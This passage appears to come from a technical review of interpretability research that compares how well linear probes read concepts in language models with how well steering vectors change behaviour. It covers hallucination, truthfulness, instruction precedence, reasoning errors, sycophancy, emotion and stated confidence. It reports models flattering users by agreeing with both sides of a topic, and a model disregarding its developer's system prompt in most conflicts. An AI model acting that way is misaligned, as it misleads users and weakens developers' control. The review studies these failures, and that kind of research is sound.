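Most of these steering results are averages, and an average can rise even when steering has the opposite effect on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, including TruthfulQA and a sycophancy set. Most of the sets were about a model's personality and behavior.

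For each set, they calculated the mean difference between activations for the two options and added it at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its original size. They then fitted a line to the log-odds of the target answer against steering strength. The slope is positive if steering works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

In several sets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes, even though the vector came from questions in the same set. Suppose 55% of inputs have a slope of 1 and the rest have a slope of −0.5. The average slope is 0.325, which is positive even though steering pushes 45% of the inputs the wrong way.

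Some of the variation came from the answer format. In some sets, steering worked better when the target answer was option A, and in others when it was option B. Similar differences appeared between "Yes" and "No". These differences remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they made the vectors. The vectors apparently changed more than the intended behavior, and the format determined whether the extra change helped or hurt.

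The pattern appeared in both Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and the same sets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' later finding that the steering target matters more than the source of the vector.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors still worked after they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually still worked, but their effect was weaker on average and largely failed to carry over for some behaviors. Transfer was better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people mostly want steering for situations where the model would otherwise behave differently.

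This problem could affect some of the truth results more than others. A direction learned from statements about cities closed 97% of the average gap for Spanish words, so few statements can have moved far in the wrong direction. A normalized indirect effect of 0.5 could mean that every statement moved halfway, or that 60% moved all the way while the other 40% moved back by a quarter of the gap. Sadeghi and Becker report an average gain of 0.33 in Llama's answer margin, but the margin could likewise have shrunk on many questions.

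Their PopQA experiment on steering toward "unknown" shows that the effect can depend strongly on the input. They call a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further samples, and confident if it did so in at least four. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the rate of "I don't know" answers.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Uncertain errors, random direction |
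|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +44 | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +30 | +4 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +18 | +2 | +1 |

The same vector at the same strength therefore had a large effect on the model's guesses and very little on its consistent errors. An average over both kinds of question would depend heavily on the proportion of each in the test set.

### A direction for unsupported claims

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest claim that one direction both classifies across domains and steers the model. The paper studies contextual hallucinations, which are statements that a given text contradicts or does not support. These are different from false statements, because a faithful summary of a false article is false but contains no contextual hallucination.

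O'Neill and colleagues used news summaries from two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and a set of short stories called ContraTales. Each story opens by establishing a fact, such as that a character is bald, and the last sentence may contradict it, for example by saying that he went for a haircut. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the final sentence. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.99 for CNN/DailyMail, 0.97 for XSum and 0.75 for ContraTales.

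Probes trained on one news dataset lost little accuracy on the other, while a detector based on overlapping words fell from 0.78 to 0.42 when moved from CNN/DailyMail to XSum. O'Neill and colleagues also estimated how much each layer contributed to the score of a probe at layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B. In all three datasets, the feed-forward blocks in layers 7 and 8 raised the score and the one in layer 9 lowered it. This is good evidence that the model uses similar computations for news and for stories to produce the signal the probe detects.

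The transfer test covered only the two news datasets. A version of GPT-4.1 wrote both the supported and unsupported sentences, using the same prompts for both datasets. A probe could therefore transfer partly by recognizing how the model writes when asked to invent a detail, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such artifacts may inflate the scores. The high score on ContraTales isn't evidence of transfer, because they trained that probe on ContraTales.

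For the steering experiment, they switched to the smaller Gemma 2 2B and asked it to summarize CNN/DailyMail articles. They added the probe's direction to the activation at layer 10 once, at the start of each summary, and produced 128 summaries at each steering strength. GPT-4.1 judged whether each summary contained an unsupported claim.

| Push along the hallucination direction | Summaries with hallucinations | Repetition rate |
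|---|---|---|
| +60 | 86% | Below 5% |
| −60 | 35% | 84% |

The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but the improvement at −60 came with severe repetition. A repetitive summary makes fewer new claims, so it has fewer chances to make an unsupported one. The probe may also partly detect repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran a probe from Gemma 2 9B on a million passages of unrelated text, the passages with the lowest hallucination scores were consistently repetitive.

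Repetition can't explain the increase in hallucinations at +60. General disruption of the model might explain it, since a model that can't process the article properly will also make unsupported claims. O'Neill and colleagues describe no comparison with random directions of the same length, which could test this.

This study tested steering and transfer in mostly different settings. The classifier transferred between CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, while the direction steered CNN/DailyMail summaries in Gemma 2 2B at layer 10. The study did not test steering on XSum summaries or ContraTales endings. A direct test would be to learn the direction from CNN/DailyMail, use it to steer the other two tasks in the same model, and compare hallucination rates only among outputs with similar amounts of repetition.

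## Reading and steering compared for other concepts and during training

In 2026, researchers reported similar gaps between reading and steering for concepts other than truth: whether a model obeys its developer or its user, whether it follows a mistake in its own reasoning, and whether it agrees with a user. For other concepts, steering along a readable direction worked well and also worked on new subjects.

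### Which instruction wins

Developers usually give a language model standing instructions in a system prompt. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between these instructions and the user's, such as a system prompt with an instruction to use JSON (a structured data format) and a user who asks for plain text. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts.

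Probes on the last activation of the prompt predicted which of the two conflicting instructions the model would follow. With both outcomes weighted equally, the best accuracy was 0.81 for the mean difference, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the discriminant direction. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which one was in the system prompt reached 0.80, only 0.01 below the mean difference.

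Balp-Straffon and colleagues then steered the model on four of the conflicts. They counted only coherent outputs because, at one setting, compliance appeared to rise to 28%, but 98% of the outputs were repetitive loops.

| Direction added | Share of coherent outputs that follow the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Discriminant direction | 0.156 |
| Probe for a single conflict, strength 5 | 0.11–0.26 |
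| Average of the four single-conflict probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four single-conflict probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |

At layer 12, the discriminant direction separated the outcomes of these four conflicts better than any other direction, but steering with it hardly changed them. Its cosine with the mean difference averaged 0.022 across layers, about what two random directions would have. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the mean difference, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would have worked better here, as it did for truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's study.

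Averaging may help because it shrinks the parts of the four probes that they don't share. Suppose each probe has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with a shared direction, and their remaining parts are orthogonal to one another. The average of the four has a cosine of 0.76 with the shared direction. A single probe trained on all four conflicts together steered less well than the average, although the two had a high cosine. The conflicts with the largest shifts in activation dominated that joint probe. Ying and colleagues took their general truth direction from joint probes, so an average of separately trained truth probes would be a natural alternative to test.

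Some of the gain may come from the vector favoring one format or tense, rather than changing which instruction takes precedence. Each conflict has two arrangements, because either instruction can be in the system prompt. For lists (bulleted or numbered) and greetings ("Hello" or "Greetings"), the model followed the system prompt more than 65% of the time in both arrangements. For JSON against plain text, it did so 85% of the time in one arrangement and almost never in the other. Past against present tense showed the same pattern, with 95% in the better arrangement. A preference for one format or tense would produce this pattern, so only the lists and greetings are clear evidence of a change in precedence.

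### Errors in a chain of reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct step-by-step solutions written by Gemma 2 9B, introduced an error into one step, removed the text after it and had the model continue. In 28% of the continuations, the model followed the error to a wrong answer. In the rest, it either corrected the error openly or reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

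A linear probe predicted whether the model would follow the error with an AUROC of 0.78. Jia and Mu then steered at layer 21 along a logistic regression probe's direction, at strengths from −10 to 10. Across 11,556 generations, including controls, the probe direction did no better than four random directions. None of the 726 continuations that had ignored the error changed type, and nearly all of those that had followed it still did so.

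The probe may have been detecting how hard the question was. The model followed the error in 4% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22% on general knowledge and 41% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With these rates, a predictor given only the question's dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.65. Difficulty also varied widely within the datasets, so a probe for difficulty could score higher. Steering the model's activations toward "easy question" would not necessarily help it detect a mistake.

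Jia and Mu changed more continuations when they steered with eight directions at once. At the largest strength tested, 14 of the 57 continuations that had followed the error changed type, or 25% (95% confidence interval 15% to 37%), compared with at most 5% for any single direction. Eight directions built from the mean difference and the main axes of variation had less effect, so using several directions is not enough by itself. The effect was strongest at the largest strength tested, so a larger push might have changed more continuations.

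Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a much smaller model, with 3 million parameters, to combine six numbers into a target number, backtracking from dead ends. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether its final answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. But adding probe directions to the model's activations didn't consistently improve its reasoning. Neither did adding mean differences or vectors optimized to make correct answers more likely. One reason could be that a constant vector doesn't contain the missing arithmetic step, which is different for every puzzle.

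### Agreeing with a user

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested Llama 3 8B for sycophancy by presenting it with both sides of each topic in separate conversations. For example, a user said in one conversation that cats are better than dogs and in another that dogs are better than cats, and each time asked if the model agreed. Buchan called a topic sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. On established facts, such as the shape of the Earth, the model rejected the false side and usually agreed with the true one.

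The steering vector was the average activation before disagreement minus the average activation before agreement, at layer 8. Adding it reduced agreement on sycophantic topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%, and agreement with correct facts by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. The two reductions differed by 75 percentage points with the steering vector and by 7 with random directions, which were tested on some of the items.

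Buchan also compared the main axes of variation for the two kinds of agreement. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, their similarity was 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. The steering vector overlapped about equally with both sets of axes. Buchan concludes that the two kinds of agreement are distinguishable in the model's activations, but that this intervention can't target just one of them.

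The experiment did not test steering with a direction trained to separate sycophantic from factual agreement, so some direction might still change them separately. The sycophantic topics were also mostly matters of taste, while the factual ones were mostly about science and history, so the different axes may reflect the subject matter as well as the kind of agreement.

The large difference in effect may only reflect how confident the model was before steering. A shift in log-odds that lowers a 93% chance of agreement to 8% would lower a 99.9% chance only to 87%. Buchan argues that the similar starting rates rule out this kind of explanation, but 20 answers per statement are too few to tell 99.9% from 98%.

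The side effect on facts also depended on the prompt. The main experiment prompted the model to answer as a friend in casual conversation. With weaker steering, agreement with correct facts fell by only 3% under this prompt, but from 100% to 70% under a neutral one.

### Different layers for reading and steering

The choice of layer also matters for concepts other than truth. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared layers in three omni-modal models, which process text, audio and images in one residual stream. They trained probes to recognize emotions and steered the models' writing toward emotions such as joy. A separate classifier measured the emotion in the resulting text.

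In Qwen2.5-Omni, probes were most accurate at layer 27, the last layer. Adding a joy vector there raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.021, about the same as a random vector did (0.019). Adding joy vectors at four earlier layers raised the probability by 0.549. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but that figure compares four additions with one. A single addition at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27.

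To explain the gap, they propose that steering works best where the concept is already readable and enough layers remain to act on the change. If *p*(*L*) is the probe's accuracy at layer *L* and *N* is the last layer, the steering effect is proportional to

max(0, *p*(*L*) − θ) × max(0, *N* − *L* − τ).

Steering works only at layers whose accuracy exceeds a threshold θ and which are followed by more than τ layers. Wang and colleagues chose θ and τ separately for each model.

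| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Best steering layer under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 16 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 10 |

The two good matches are weak support for the formula, because it has two adjustable numbers, θ and τ, to fit one layer per model. The failure on MiniCPM is more informative, because no values of θ and τ let the formula place the best steering layer after the best reading layer. After the best reading layer, the probe is no more accurate and fewer layers remain, so neither factor in the formula can rise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a third factor, specific to each model, determines where steering can begin to work.

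MiniCPM may also be a poor test of the formula, because it is hard to tell which layer is best in a model that barely responds to steering. When Wang and colleagues added joy vectors at four of MiniCPM's layers, the probability of joy rose by only 0.022, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Even in Qwen, where the best layers for reading and steering were seven apart, the probe had reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, where steering worked best. Using layer 20 for both would therefore lose little accuracy, whereas using layer 27 for both would lose nearly all the steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker found the same kind of imbalance for truthfulness.

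Wang and colleagues also recommend steering in the middle to late layers of any model, because the best layers in their three models were 48% to 74% of the way through. Sadeghi and Becker's best layer for steering truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B was earlier than that, so the range doesn't hold for every concept and model.

### Reading and steering during training

If a model first learns to represent a property and later learns to use it, a probe should succeed before steering does. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) looked for this order in Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints saved during training. The study covers six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

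At each checkpoint, Xun trained a logistic regression probe to predict the label in four kinds of answer-format task. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onward. The models' own answers improved much later. The AUROC of the 12B model's own answer score rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training.

Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, at one site and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for the random directions. Of the other five, steering lowered the score of the correct answer in four and raised it in one, the 12B model at step 8,000.

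Chance alone would put about two of 48 results outside that range. The four negative results are harder to attribute to chance because they all came from the first two checkpoints. The positive result is weaker. No effect in the study exceeded 0.016 logits, which would change the odds of the correct answer by 1.6%. By comparison, a random direction in the 12B model typically had an effect of about 0.033 logits.

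Steering effects are harder to compare across training because the relative size of the push changed. In the 12B model, the typical component of an activation along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so a push of length 1 was 26 times the typical component at the start and less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that stronger and weaker pushes also had flat effects in the 43 null cases, which makes a badly chosen push size a less likely explanation for those results.

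The early probe results may reflect the prompts more than the models. When a model's answers are close to guesswork, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 could be picking up the label from traces of the prompt's wording. Probing the untrained network would test this, but the study's first checkpoint is step 1,000. The lack of a useful steering effect before a model has learned the task is also unsurprising. The null steering results late in training are better evidence of a gap between reading and steering, because by then the models' answers did carry information about the label.

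This single-author preprint studies small, older models on tasks that are narrow contrasts in answer format. It tests only one weak intervention, adding a logistic regression direction at one site, and does not test the mean-difference direction. A smaller replication on two OLMo 2 models found the same order with weaker effects. The study is reasonable evidence that a concept can become readable long before this kind of steering works, but it doesn't show when other kinds of steering would begin to work.

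### Steering that carries over to new subjects

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a direction that tracks a model's stated confidence and also steers it in new domains. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that they could solve a mathematics problem, without solving it. Eleven versions of the prompt encouraged different levels of confidence. For each problem, Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings, then averaged these differences across problems to get the direction. Because each subtraction compares activations for the same problem, the direction can't merely reflect which problems are hard.

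They added this vector while the models rated their confidence on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Each cell shows the average stated confidence with the strongest negative steering, no steering, and the strongest positive steering.

| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 / 18.7 / 76.2 | 6.0 / 24.2 / 76.5 | 5.6 / 21.9 / 75.7 |
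| Mistral 7B | 8.1 / 33.8 / 86.4 | 10.8 / 41.0 / 85.0 | 12.9 / 43.2 / 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3 / 64.0 / 68.8 | 52.7 / 59.2 / 64.3 | 52.2 / 59.6 / 62.9 |

The strongest steering vectors were three quarters as long as a typical activation, which is enough to disrupt a model badly, and Miao and Ungar report no control using random directions. But general disruption would not easily explain why confidence rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering on all three datasets.

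The effects in Qwen were much smaller. Miao and Ungar note that Qwen starts out more confident, which leaves less room to rise, but its confidence also fell very little under negative steering. In their main steering experiment, which was not limited to the mathematics vector, Qwen's ratings moved by 63 points on mathematics and only 12 to 22 points on the other three datasets. The weak transfer may therefore depend more on the target datasets than on the vector, as Nguyen and colleagues found for models' mentions of hints.

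The model had to produce a confidence rating on every dataset, so the behavior stayed the same. The behavior also stayed the same in Marks and Tegmark's transfer from cities to Spanish words. A vector may transfer more easily when only the subject changes. The confidence vector also changes a model's stated confidence without making the model more reliable. In Qwen, the directions that predicted the model's accuracy and its stated confidence had a cosine below 0.04.

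Steering can also succeed where a researcher can't read the answer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. A function vector is the average activation after a prompt with worked examples minus the average after a prompt without them. Nadaf looked for the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier activation to rank possible next tokens. Answers counted as readable if the right token was among the top ten in more than 10% of cases at some layer, and steering counted as successful if more than 10% of steered answers were correct.

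Nadaf tested 12 tasks in six models, which gave 72 pairs:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

Readability and steerability usually went together, but neither guaranteed the other. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adding a function vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, although the logit lens ranked it in the top ten in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. A small nonlinear network trained to read the answers recovered them in five of the ten unreadable pairs. The three pairs that were readable but not steerable are weaker evidence than they seem, because two of them involve reversing the sentiment of a text. For those two, "readable" meant classifying the text as positive or negative, and guessing would be right far more than 10% of the time.

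Nadaf looked for the answer in the activations of prompts without examples, whereas the function vector captures how examples change the activations. The ten unreadable pairs therefore don't show that a probe would fail along the vector itself. The vector can encode the instruction to name a capital without encoding "Paris", which later layers can then compute. A probe trained to detect whether a prompt contains worked examples might well succeed along it.
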